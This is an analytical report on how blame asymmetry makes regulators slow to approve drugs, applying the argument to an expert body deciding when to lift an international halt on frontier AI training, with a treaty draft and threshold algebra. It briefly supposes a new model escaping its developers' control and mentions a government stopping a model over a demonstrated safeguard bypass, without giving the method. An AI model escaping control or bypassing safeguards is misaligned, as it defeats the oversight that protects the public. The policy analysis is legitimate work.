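# Blame Asymmetry and the Lifting of Bans: From Drug Approval to an AI Halt

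## The two errors in keeping or lifting a ban

Blame asymmetry is the tendency of the public, the press and politicians to punish officials more for allowing something harmful than for blocking something equally beneficial. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell, have long argued that this makes the agency too slow to approve drugs, and they describe the patients who die waiting as an "invisible graveyard". If the reasoning is sound, it applies to any group of experts with the power to keep something banned. Governments may one day need such a group for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers have proposed an international halt on training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a halt could last for decades, and somebody would have to decide when to end it.

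### Two ways of getting it wrong

Suppose the trials of a new heart drug leave room for doubt, but the drug would in fact save 1,000 patients a year and kill 100 through side effects. Each year that the FDA keeps it off the market causes a net loss of 900 lives. This is a wrongful delay, which means keeping out something that would have done more good than harm. If the drug would instead kill 1,000 patients a year and save 100, letting doctors prescribe it would be a wrongful approval, which means allowing something that turns out to do more harm than good.

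An outright refusal also counts as a very long delay, but researchers usually study speed and refusal separately. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a scoping review, includes ten studies of FDA decisions whose main outcome was review time and five whose main outcome was the verdict. Findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

Both definitions depend only on outcomes. An official can do everything right and still commit a wrongful approval, because a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably not show up in a trial of 3,000. Carpenter and Ting, who have studied the FDA's mistakes, define error more narrowly, requiring some fault. As *When Public Health Goes Wrong* summarises their view, a drug's withdrawal need not mean that the regulator erred, provided that the approval process could not have revealed the harm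 and the agency monitored the drug properly afterwards. The broader sense is more useful here because whether blame follows the outcome or the quality of the decision is part of the dispute.

The same two errors can occur with a ban on AI training. Suppose governments have stopped companies from training models above a certain size, and an expert panel is deciding whether to let them resume. If the panel lets them, and a new model escapes its developers' control or helps someone make a biological weapon, causing damage that outweighs the new models' benefits, the panel has lifted the ban too early, which is a wrongful approval. If the panel refuses, but the models would have behaved well and found a cancer treatment five years sooner, it has kept the ban too long, which is a wrongful delay.

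Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes both errors in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". His father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

Much of the literature calls these errors "Type I" and "Type II", but which is which depends on the starting hypothesis. In statistics, a Type I error is the rejection of a starting hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error is the failure to reject one that is false. Writers on drugs commonly start from the hypothesis that the drug does not work or is no better than the alternative, so approving a bad drug is the Type I error. The scoping review of FDA decisions follows this usage, as does *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, which takes its definitions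 from Manski. There, a Type I error occurs when the regulator approves an inferior drug on preliminary data, and a Type II error occurs when a better drug fails to win approval because its data are still immature.

A writer can also start from the opposite presumption, that a product is safe unless tests show danger. A harmful product that is approved is then a Type II error. This usage is natural when testers are searching an AI model for dangerous behaviour. Because the same label can stand for opposite mistakes, this report uses "wrongful approval" and "wrongful delay" from here on.

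### What happens if nobody decides

Lifting an existing ban differs from licensing a new product, though both are decisions about whether to allow something risky. A company that wants a new drug approved pays for the trials, gives the FDA the data and complains when the answer is slow. The agency has usually not ruled on that drug before, so approving it contradicts nobody. A ban, however, exists because people in authority concluded that something was dangerous. Whoever lifts it is telling them, or their successors, that the danger has passed or was never there.

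Evidence of safety is also harder to gather under an AI halt than under a drug ban. Companies can test an unapproved drug on volunteers under supervision, but a ban on training large models stops anyone from training one to find out whether it is safe, unless the rules make an exception.

In both settings, much depends on the default, meaning what happens if the deciding body does nothing. A drug without approval stays off the market, and a ban without an end date stays in force. Officials can therefore cause a wrongful delay by doing nothing, while a wrongful approval requires a named official's signature. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* also covers the work of Heimann, who separates errors of commission, in which an agency carries out the wrong policy, from errors of omission, in which it fails to act when it should. Under the usual default, wrongful approval is the error of commission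 and wrongful delay is the error of omission. An expiry date reverses this, because the ban lapses if the experts do nothing, and keeping it takes a vote.

One stop on a frontier model has already begun and ended. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. Officials cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do the same.

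In the terms used here, the government feared a wrongful approval and the company complained of a wrongful delay. Access came back in stages, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The episode lasted nineteen days, but it is weak evidence about a general halt because one company had strong reasons to press for the model's return and had one known defect to fix.

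### What a halt on frontier AI would look like

A halt here means a binding stop or cap on training AI models above a set level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for one, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is their term for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment, which means making such a system pursue aims that people want, before somebody builds one. They also write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If both figures are even roughly right, either error would do far more harm than any mistake about a single drug.

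The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps performed. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit would immediately restrict training at a scale developers have already reached, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

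Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after about fifteen months, a training run at the limit would match a 2025 model that took four times as much computation. They want China and the United States to join from the start. If only the United States paused, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

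Two organs would run the agreement. The Executive Council would consist at first of the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body would employ the experts, under a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years, may reappoint once and can recall at any time. Their powers over the limits are uneven:

| Decision under the draft | Who has to act | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Change a limit at once because waiting is a security risk | The Director-General alone | The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it |
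| Raise the limit on training | The technical body proposes, and the United States and China both agree | The limit stays where it is |
| Exempt an activity such as medical AI, even above the limit | The technical body, subject to a veto by either country | No exemption |
| Amend an article, including the one on duration | The United States and China both agree | The agreement continues |

In practice, a single official can tighten the halt overnight, while loosening it requires the consent of the experts and two rival governments. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The exemptions are the closest match to what the FDA does, since there is a particular activity to judge and presumably someone asking for permission. They also offer a way around the evidence problem, because the technical body could allow large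 runs for safety evaluations.

The agreement would last indefinitely. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but the halt would not lapse if a conference ended without a decision. To leave, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it would still face sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes if other states had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

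The drafters offer conditions for ending the halt and describe them as open to debate. Alignment research should be a strong field with a years-long record of solving its problems, and there should be an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop the technology with due caution. World leaders might add demands about unemployment or the concentration of power.

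The drafters give no number or test for any of this. They do not say how many years make a record or how many dissenters would spoil a consensus, so those decisions would fall largely to whoever sits on the technical body at the time. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses "relaxation condition" for a term in an agreement that loosens the limits once the parties meet it, and proposes that a new organisation write such conditions after the halt has begun.

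### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international AI halt is in force. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when it may start again.

The debate over slowing down has nonetheless moved quickly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September, Perez reports, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off the first phase of training its next model until at least January. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called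 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) instead argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. It names the agreement by Scher and colleagues as one model for that slowdown.

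The steps so far are small compared with a halt. Lifland estimates that delaying that first phase of training by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. But even the milder plans require someone's approval. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI that would require safeguards before each step up in capability. Some person or panel would have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

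Under a full halt, the experts who decide whether to lift or loosen it would form what one might call a resumption body. The closest equivalent in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the technical body, although it shares the power with two governments. The council could amend the agreement without the experts' support, but both governments seem unlikely to do so while their own experts are warning of extinction. If the experts preferred to wait, they could simply propose nothing. Would experts with this power, acting on ordinary career incentives, ever use it to lift the halt?

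## The argument that drug regulators are too cautious

The main reason for doubt is the argument that critics have pressed against the FDA for half a century.

### How the argument developed

The best-known piece of evidence is a 1974 remark by Alexander Schmidt, a medical school dean who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976, according to the guide to his papers at the Ford Library. Schmidt said he was "unable to find a single instance" in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. He thought it was clear to his staff that an official who ended a controversy by approving the drug would probably face an investigation, and one who ended it by refusing would not. *Deadly Overcaution*, a 1990 essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the fullest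 version of the remark, quoted second-hand from a book by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon.

Writers who repeat the remark have not always checked it. The New American dates it to 1974, but Econlib dates it to 1972, before Schmidt took office. The later date is more plausible, since records of the U.S. Senate (1974) list him as a witness that August, on the same day as the president of the drug manufacturers' association. But Schmidt was complaining about Congress. He rejected the industry's charge that the FDA had caused a lag in American medicine, as the Ford Library guide also records.

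The charge that regulators are too cautious grew out of the response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up the American application, received a presidential gold medal for doing so. In 1962 Congress passed a law that made companies prove a drug effective as well as safe. The law also required the FDA to approve each application, where previously an application had succeeded unless the agency rejected it. Within a few years many drugs were reaching British patients well before American ones, and critics called the gap the "drug lag". Wardell, in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, counted forty countries that had approved lithium for mania before the United States did, and fifty that had approved the tuberculosis drug rifampin. Economists, starting with Sam Peltzman, tried to measure the harm done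 by such delays.

The economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok later illustrated the argument in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a newly approved drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television crews film him in hospital, reporters interview his parents, and the officials who approved the drug get some of the blame. If Tommy instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug would have saved him. Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that such patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". He used the phrase again during the Covid-19 pandemic in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), after slow approval of home tests had led the *New York Times* to take the complaint seriously.

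Most of these writers want to end the FDA's power to forbid drugs. Under the Competitive Enterprise Institute essay's proposal, doctors could prescribe unapproved drugs that carry a warning. Klein and Tabarrok would drop the requirement to prove that a drug works. Their account of officials' incentives could be right even if both proposals are bad.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

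1. Both errors cost lives. Patients die when a regulator lets a harmful drug through, and they die when it keeps a useful one out.
2. People can name the victims of a wrongful approval. The victims of a wrongful delay are statistical, which means that an estimate can count them but nobody can say who they were.
3. Blame follows the victims whom people can name.
4. Officials respond to blame, because it can damage their careers and their agency.
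5. Officials therefore demand more evidence before approving a drug than patients' interests warrant.

The least controversial step in the argument is counting both the deaths that faster approvals would cause and the deaths they would prevent. Klein and Tabarrok point out that if faster approvals caused a few hundred extra deaths and saved several thousand patients, patients would be better off on balance. Someone could still hold that it is worse for an official to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. That view might justify some caution on moral grounds, but it would not make the caution good for patients, and the argument's conclusion is about patients' interests.

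The victims of delay stay unnamed because hardly anyone can connect a death with a missing drug. Families do not follow drug applications or foreign medical news, so they know only that their doctor has nothing left to offer. The manufacturer can make the connection, but it has reason to keep quiet because it will need the same agency's goodwill for its next product.

The law shields FDA reviewers from liability for negligence, but they still have to fear hearings, television exposés and newspaper condemnation. Henry Miller, who worked at the agency from 1979 to 1994, writes in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology) that approving a harmful product can end a career, while holding back a good one is usually a "nonevent".

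The conclusion in the fifth line does not quite follow from the other four. It also requires that the fear of blame be stronger than the pressure to approve from companies, patients and sympathetic politicians, and that officials would apply roughly the right standard of evidence if nobody blamed them. If they would otherwise trust company data too readily, some fear of blame would improve their decisions.

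Regulators can be cautious for reasons other than blame. Wardell (1978), in *Controls of Drug Utilization*, observed that approval moves a drug almost overnight from a few hundred or thousand trial patients to perhaps several million, under heavy promotion. Regulators who cannot control how doctors will use the drug lean towards refusal. An official who did not fear blame would still have that reason to wait, so evidence that the FDA is slow is not by itself evidence that blame is the cause.

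### The case of beta blockers

Critics' most frequent example is beta blockers, heart drugs that block the effects of adrenaline. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did, and only for limited uses. It held back newer ones because it suspected that some caused tumours, and it made companies test for this in long-term animal studies. In November 1981 it approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, the use on which most estimates of lives lost are based. The critics disagree about the dates in between. The Competitive Enterprise Institute essay describes a ten-year delay that ended in 1976, while Klein and Tabarrok, in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, say the agency did not allow propranolol for high blood pressure and angina until 1978.

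Either error could have killed people in this case. Donald Kennedy, then the FDA's commissioner, wrote in 1978 that the animal tests had spared Americans a potentially dangerous exposure, since some beta blockers appeared able to cause tumours. Wardell answered that practolol, which the FDA had kept out, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally, and that its toxicity would be small and controllable. Practolol did harm some patients. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) lists about 1,000 injury claims against it in Britain, 100 of them severe.

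The contrast between named and statistical victims is weaker here than the critics suggest. Doctors expect heart patients to die of heart attacks, and nobody could tell whether a beta blocker would have saved an American who died of a second one in 1978. But cancer is also common, and nobody could tell whether a heart drug had caused a tumour that appeared years after a patient started taking it. The cancer patient, however, would know about the drug and could suspect it.

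The Competitive Enterprise Institute essay argues that discovering tumours after approval would have devastated the agency, while thousands of deaths from delay had almost no political effect. By the end, though, the deaths did have some political effect. On 2 November 1981 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headed "100,000 Killed", and the new commissioner, Arthur Hayes, defended the agency in a letter the paper printed sixteen days later.

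Nobody has shown that fear of blame caused the delay. Kennedy gave a scientific reason, and the critics inferred the political one. Wardell, a critic of the agency at the time, blamed much of the problem on individual reviewers and poor management. He reported that new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division had cleared its backlog of blood pressure drugs. Congress and the press had presumably not changed how they treated the agency, so the incentives they created cannot explain the whole delay.

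#### How many deaths?

Gieringer made the most careful estimate. A trial published seven months before the approval had shown that timolol cut deaths from second heart attacks, and the FDA projected that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year. At that rate, seven months of delay comes to roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell had found clinical evidence for this use of beta blockers as early as 1974, so Gieringer also multiplied the yearly figure by seven and got about 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

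| When the delay began | Length | Share of eligible patients taking the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the timolol trial, 1981 | 7 months | All | 4,000 to 5,800 |
| First clinical evidence, 1974 | 7 years | All | 45,000 to 70,000 |
| First clinical evidence, 1974 | 7 years | One third (an illustration) | 15,000 to 23,000 |

The yearly figure is the best-supported part, because it rests on a trial and comes from the agency that had the least reason to exaggerate it. But it is the number of lives the drug could save, and doctors adopt new drugs slowly. Gieringer concedes that drugs for high blood pressure were little used for years after approval, until a public education campaign got patients to take them. He also notes that American doctors could already legally prescribe propranolol to prevent second heart attacks, although they are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug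 for a use the FDA has not approved.

The same problem affects other estimates of this kind. The Competitive Enterprise Institute essay attributes 8,000 to 15,000 deaths to a nine-and-a-half-month review of the ulcer drug misoprostol, assuming that every patient at risk would have taken the drug. The essay's defence is that, without the review, the drug would have reached its eventual level of use nine and a half months earlier. That is right, but it is a reason to multiply the estimate by the share of those patients who eventually took the drug.

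The choice of starting date matters even more, since it changes the total twelvefold. The definition of wrongful delay used here depends only on outcomes, so every year without a useful drug counts, including years when nobody could have been sure that it worked. The total is a fair measure of the combined harm from ignorance and caution, but it is little help in judging whether the FDA demanded too much evidence. That depends on how convincing the 1974 studies were to someone who had not seen the 1981 trial, a question that critics who quote the larger total tend to skip.

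It is reasonable to conclude that the delay caused at least several thousand deaths, and quite possibly tens of thousands. The figure of 100,000 repeated in The New American is well above the top of Gieringer's range.

### Whom people blame

The beta blocker case leaves open whether blame works the way the argument requires. Victims of a wrongful approval are easiest to name when the drug causes a rare and distinctive injury, as thalidomide did. The link is often less clear. Willman, a reporter who won a Pulitzer Prize for exposing deaths linked to FDA-approved drugs, could report only that the diet pill Redux was identified as a suspect in 123 deaths in reports to the agency. Still, a reporter could visit those 123 families, and no such list exists for a drug that never reached the market. The premise about naming victims is therefore generally true.

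It is harder to establish whether blame follows the naming. Psychologists have studied two relevant effects, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal or greater harm from not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children, and participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child. Vaccination saves lives on balance at any rate below 10. Most participants stopped well below 9, and the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. Participants also showed this reluctance when they played a policymaker deciding for large numbers of children, which is close to the FDA's position. Some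 said they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths from the flu.

Connolly and Reb (2003) argued in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* that this research had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a mistake. The finding about blame has held up better. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a classic experiment with 313 people in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*. Participants read about a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a dish that will make the opponent ill. In one version the player recommends the dish, and in another he says nothing while the opponent picks it. Participants judged the player's behavior more immoral, and him more responsible, when he recommended the dish, by roughly half a standard deviation.

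*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. This means the average person judging a harmful act is harsher than about two-thirds of people judging a harmful omission. The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, which fits the argument about the FDA. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The finding may not fully apply to FDA reviewers, because they are paid to decide, whereas a tennis player has no duty to warn his opponent. People may be less forgiving of inaction by someone whose job is to act.

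The other effect, the identifiable-victim effect, matches the argument's wording more closely. It is the tendency to respond more strongly to one person we can picture than to many we cannot. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a hunger charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

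Later studies have found little or no support for that result. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that an identifiable victim explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how people responded. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reran the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and found no effect, although their participants gave imaginary money. *Revisiting the Impact of Singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) found no difference between a single identifiable victim and a single unidentifiable one across 2,003 participants.

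These experiments measure generosity, and blame might behave differently. A named victim gives newspapers a case to report and provides witnesses for hearings, whether or not readers feel any extra sympathy. So the failed replications weaken the psychological version of the premise but not this more practical version.

The historical record is a problem for the practical version too. If blame for delay depended on named victims, it would appear whenever patients knew what they were missing. It did appear in the AIDS epidemic, when patients knew which drugs were in trials and demonstrated at FDA headquarters in October 1988. The agency had by then approved the AIDS drug AZT in 107 days. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, describes a contrary case in a passage quoted by Econlib. A few hundred babies in the country could not digest food and depended on an intravenous fluid. In the 1990s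 researchers concluded that the approved version was harming them because it contained too little fish oil. Their doctors knew what was missing, but by Alexander's account the FDA did not approve the corrected fluid until 2018, and hardly anyone outside medicine noticed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute essay itself attributes the AIDS exception to the political power of gay Americans, which suggests that blame for delay depends more on whether victims are organised than on whether they can be named.

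Organisations can also stir up blame for delay without naming any victims. In 1993 the Washington Legal Foundation ran newspaper advertisements, one of which read, "If the FDA kills you, it's just being cautious."

Congress has also changed its behaviour. According to Gieringer, it held hearings on the drug lag five years after Schmidt's remark. Its own auditors criticised the FDA's slowness in 1980. But a 2019 Cato Institute article complains that congressional oversight still rarely looks at slow approvals, because injured patients and their families make for more exciting sessions.

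The third premise, that blame follows named victims, is therefore the weakest. There is better evidence that people blame officials more for what they do than for what they fail to do. Most of the argument still holds if this claim replaces the third premise, but the asymmetry then depends on which choice counts as doing nothing.

### How officials respond to blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. *The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) extended the idea to officials and held that blame depends on people perceiving both that someone suffered an avoidable harm and that a particular person or body was responsible. People are unlikely to perceive either when the harm comes from a drug being unavailable.

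Delay is only one of many ways Hood's officials can protect themselves, however. They can change how the public sees a decision, hand the responsibility to someone else, or follow a procedure that is hard to criticise. An FDA official who sends a doubtful drug to an outside committee and takes its advice can use that advice to defend either approving or refusing the drug.

The best survey evidence comes from *C.Y.A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2019), a study of 950 managers in a large public administration. It counted a decision as defensive if the manager knew which option was best for the organisation but chose a worse one for self-protection. About 80% of the managers admitted that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year was defensive, and on average about a quarter of the ten were. The true share may be higher, because people seldom exaggerate this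 sort of failing. But the managers did not regulate drugs, and a defensive decision need not be a refusal, since it could also mean approving what a powerful superior wants.

The evidence from inside the FDA is mostly anecdotal. Miller led the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, and the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Klein and Tabarrok's *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes an account in which his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the supervisor's fear of blame did not decide the outcome.

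Fear of blame can also push officials to approve drugs faster. In May 1987 an FDA advisory committee voted against TPA, a drug that dissolves the clots behind heart attacks, because it wanted proof that patients lived longer. The *Wall Street Journal* attacked the decision in a series of articles, and an editorial in *Science* referred to blood on the agency's hands. The FDA approved TPA around the end of that year. This sequence is at least as suggestive as the stories critics tell about delay, though it does not prove that the criticism influenced the agency.

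A survey of the FDA's medical officers by the consumer group Public Citizen offers similar evidence. Thirty-four reported more pressure to approve new drugs than before 1995, and twelve named a total of 25 drugs they thought the agency had approved too fast. Public Citizen wanted stricter regulation, and officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even so, many of the officials the argument describes felt pressure to approve drugs, not to hold them back. Officials do respond to blame, but that premise does not establish whether blame makes them more or less cautious.

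### Too slow is not the same as never

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that the FDA approves good drugs later than it should and rejects some that it should accept. Concluding that officials in this position will never approve anything would require much more support. Alexander comes close to that conclusion when he writes, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, that Americans are "open to paying limitless costs" to avoid a certain kind of scandal. If that were literally true, the agency would approve nothing, because every drug might cause a scandal.

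The FDA approves new drugs every year. At the end of the 1980s, when critics were angriest, an average review took about 32 months. Klein and Tabarrok's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* gives an average of 1.4 years, or about 17 months, for 1996 to 1998. The more lopsided the blame officials face, the more evidence they want, but a company with a good drug can usually keep collecting evidence until it has enough.

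Approval also brings rewards that the argument leaves out. The Competitive Enterprise Institute essay opens by complaining that the FDA presents every important approval as an achievement and that the press goes along with it. That is a fair complaint about the press, but it also shows that an official who approves a drug gets some credit along with the risk of blame.

Delay can still become permanent for a particular drug, as it nearly did for aspirin. In 1969 Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevented further heart attacks in people who had already had one. According to Wardell, an FDA reviewer demanded more data and animal studies, asked for all the world's literature on aspirin, and wanted to shut down the company's other clinical research if it went ahead. Squibb gave up. Five years later the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million publicly funded study of the same question.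 If no other body had been willing to pay for the trial, the evidence might never have arrived. A halt on large AI training runs could, by design, leave no other body able to produce the evidence.

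## How blame changes the evidence an expert demands

The reviewer in the aspirin case wanted more evidence than Squibb was willing to provide. Simple algebra shows how much more evidence officials will demand as the blame for a wrongful approval grows, and when no amount will satisfy them.

### The approval threshold

Imagine a panel deciding whether to lift a ban. Let p be the probability that lifting it would cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit people would lose by waiting if the harm would not have happened. H and B have to be in the same units, such as lives. On average, lifting the ban costs p × H. Keeping it costs (1 − p) × B, because waiting wastes the benefit only if lifting would have been safe. A panel that gives every life equal weight therefore lifts the ban when

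p × H < (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p < B / (B + H).

The fraction on the right is the approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which the panel will still lift the ban.

Now suppose that the panel's members care only about blame, and that a life lost to a wrongful approval brings them r times as much blame as a life lost to a wrongful delay. This r is the blame ratio. The members count the harm r times over, so they lift the ban only when

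p < B / (B + rH).

If the harm would be 10 and the benefit 1, the neutral panel's threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. With a blame ratio of 20, the threshold is 1/201, or 0.5%. Suppose the probability of harm is 3%. Lifting the ban then causes an expected harm of 0.3, while keeping it forgoes an expected benefit of 0.97. The panel with a blame ratio of 20 keeps the ban, even though the expected loss from keeping it is about three times as large.

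The formula multiplies the blame ratio by the size of the harm, so the bias is hard to detect from outside. A panel that refuses to lift a ban when the probability of harm is 1% may be afraid of blame, or it may have no such fear and sincerely believe that the harm would be 200 times the benefit. Its decisions would look the same in either case. To show that fear of blame affected the decision, a critic needs separate evidence about how much harm the officials expect.

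Doctors use the same algebra to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). If a treatment does nine times as much good to a sick patient as it does harm to a healthy one, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. The paper also adds a weight for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than the harms of the disease, and this weight works exactly as r does. But a patient who dreads side effects is choosing for themselves and will live with the result, whereas an official with a high blame ratio applies their own fear of blame to a decision about other people.

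Some evidence suggests that people do decide by a threshold. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefits shrank relative to the harms. Participants were also asked how much they would regret failing to help and harming someone needlessly. A threshold based on this regret alone predicted the choices only marginally better than the standard formula, and one that combined regret with calculation did best. The study was small, and its instructions stated the probability above which doctors ought to treat, so it is weak evidence about what doctors do unprompted.

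### How much more evidence

Even a threshold of 0.5% can be within reach, because evidence from repeated tests compounds. Suppose a panel starts by thinking that harm is as likely as not, then runs a series of independent tests. A safe product always passes, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. Every pass halves the odds of danger, so after four passes they are 1 to 16. The third column of the table gives the number of passes each panel would need, with the harm still ten times the benefit. The last column also assumes that one dangerous product in a hundred has a flaw that none of the tests can detect.

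| Blame ratio | Approval threshold | Passes needed | Passes needed if 1% of dangerous products pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 8 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 | No number is enough |

When tests are independent, raising the blame ratio from 1 to 20 only doubles the number of tests a panel requires. But if the product might have a flaw that no test can detect, the probability of harm never falls below about 1%, however many tests the product passes. The neutral panel still approves after four passes, while any panel with a blame ratio of 10 or more never approves.

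Officials can also end up with a very demanding standard without fearing blame. Researchers commonly accept that a new treatment works if a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment were no better than the old one. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews statistical research on what preferences would justify such a rule. One result, by Tetenov, is that for a decision-maker who wants to minimize the worst possible expected loss, the 5% rule is right only if a loss from wrongly adopting a treatment counts about 102 times as heavily as an equal loss from wrongly rejecting one. For a 1% rule, the figure is about 970.

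Those figures assume the aim is to guard against the worst case. Starting from an estimate of how likely the treatment was to work would give different figures. Even so, an official who follows statistical custom may act as though the blame ratio were about 100. Fear of blame could be one reason to follow custom, since Hood lists sticking to an accepted procedure as one way officials protect themselves.

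### Adding time

The formula so far assumes that the panel must decide on today's evidence, but in practice officials can wait and learn more. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) analyses a two-round decision in which adopting a harmful policy carries an extra weight, corresponding to r. After the first round, the decision-maker can adopt the policy, reject it, or, if the result falls between two cut-offs, pay for more data. After the second round, the decision-maker must adopt or reject the policy, and for any finite weight, some result is good enough for adoption.

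Many regulators have no final round. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled an agency that can go on reviewing a drug for as long as it likes. The agency starts with a rough guess about how many people the drug would harm each year. Trial results then arrive continuously, but chance affects them, so the agency's estimate moves up and down as it closes in on the truth. The agency approves the drug the first time the estimate falls to a limit that Carpenter calls the approval barrier. At time t this barrier is

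δA − (S(t)² / 2σ²) × F″

A is the agency's payoff from approving the drug, measured in the same units as the damage that injuries do to its reputation. The discount rate, δ, is how fast future gains and losses lose importance for the agency. Suppose the payoff from approval offsets the damage from 100 injuries today, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A drug that injures ten people a year forever then does as much damage as 100 injuries today. So the agency breaks even on approval when the drug's danger equals δA, which here is 0.1 × 100, or ten injuries a year.

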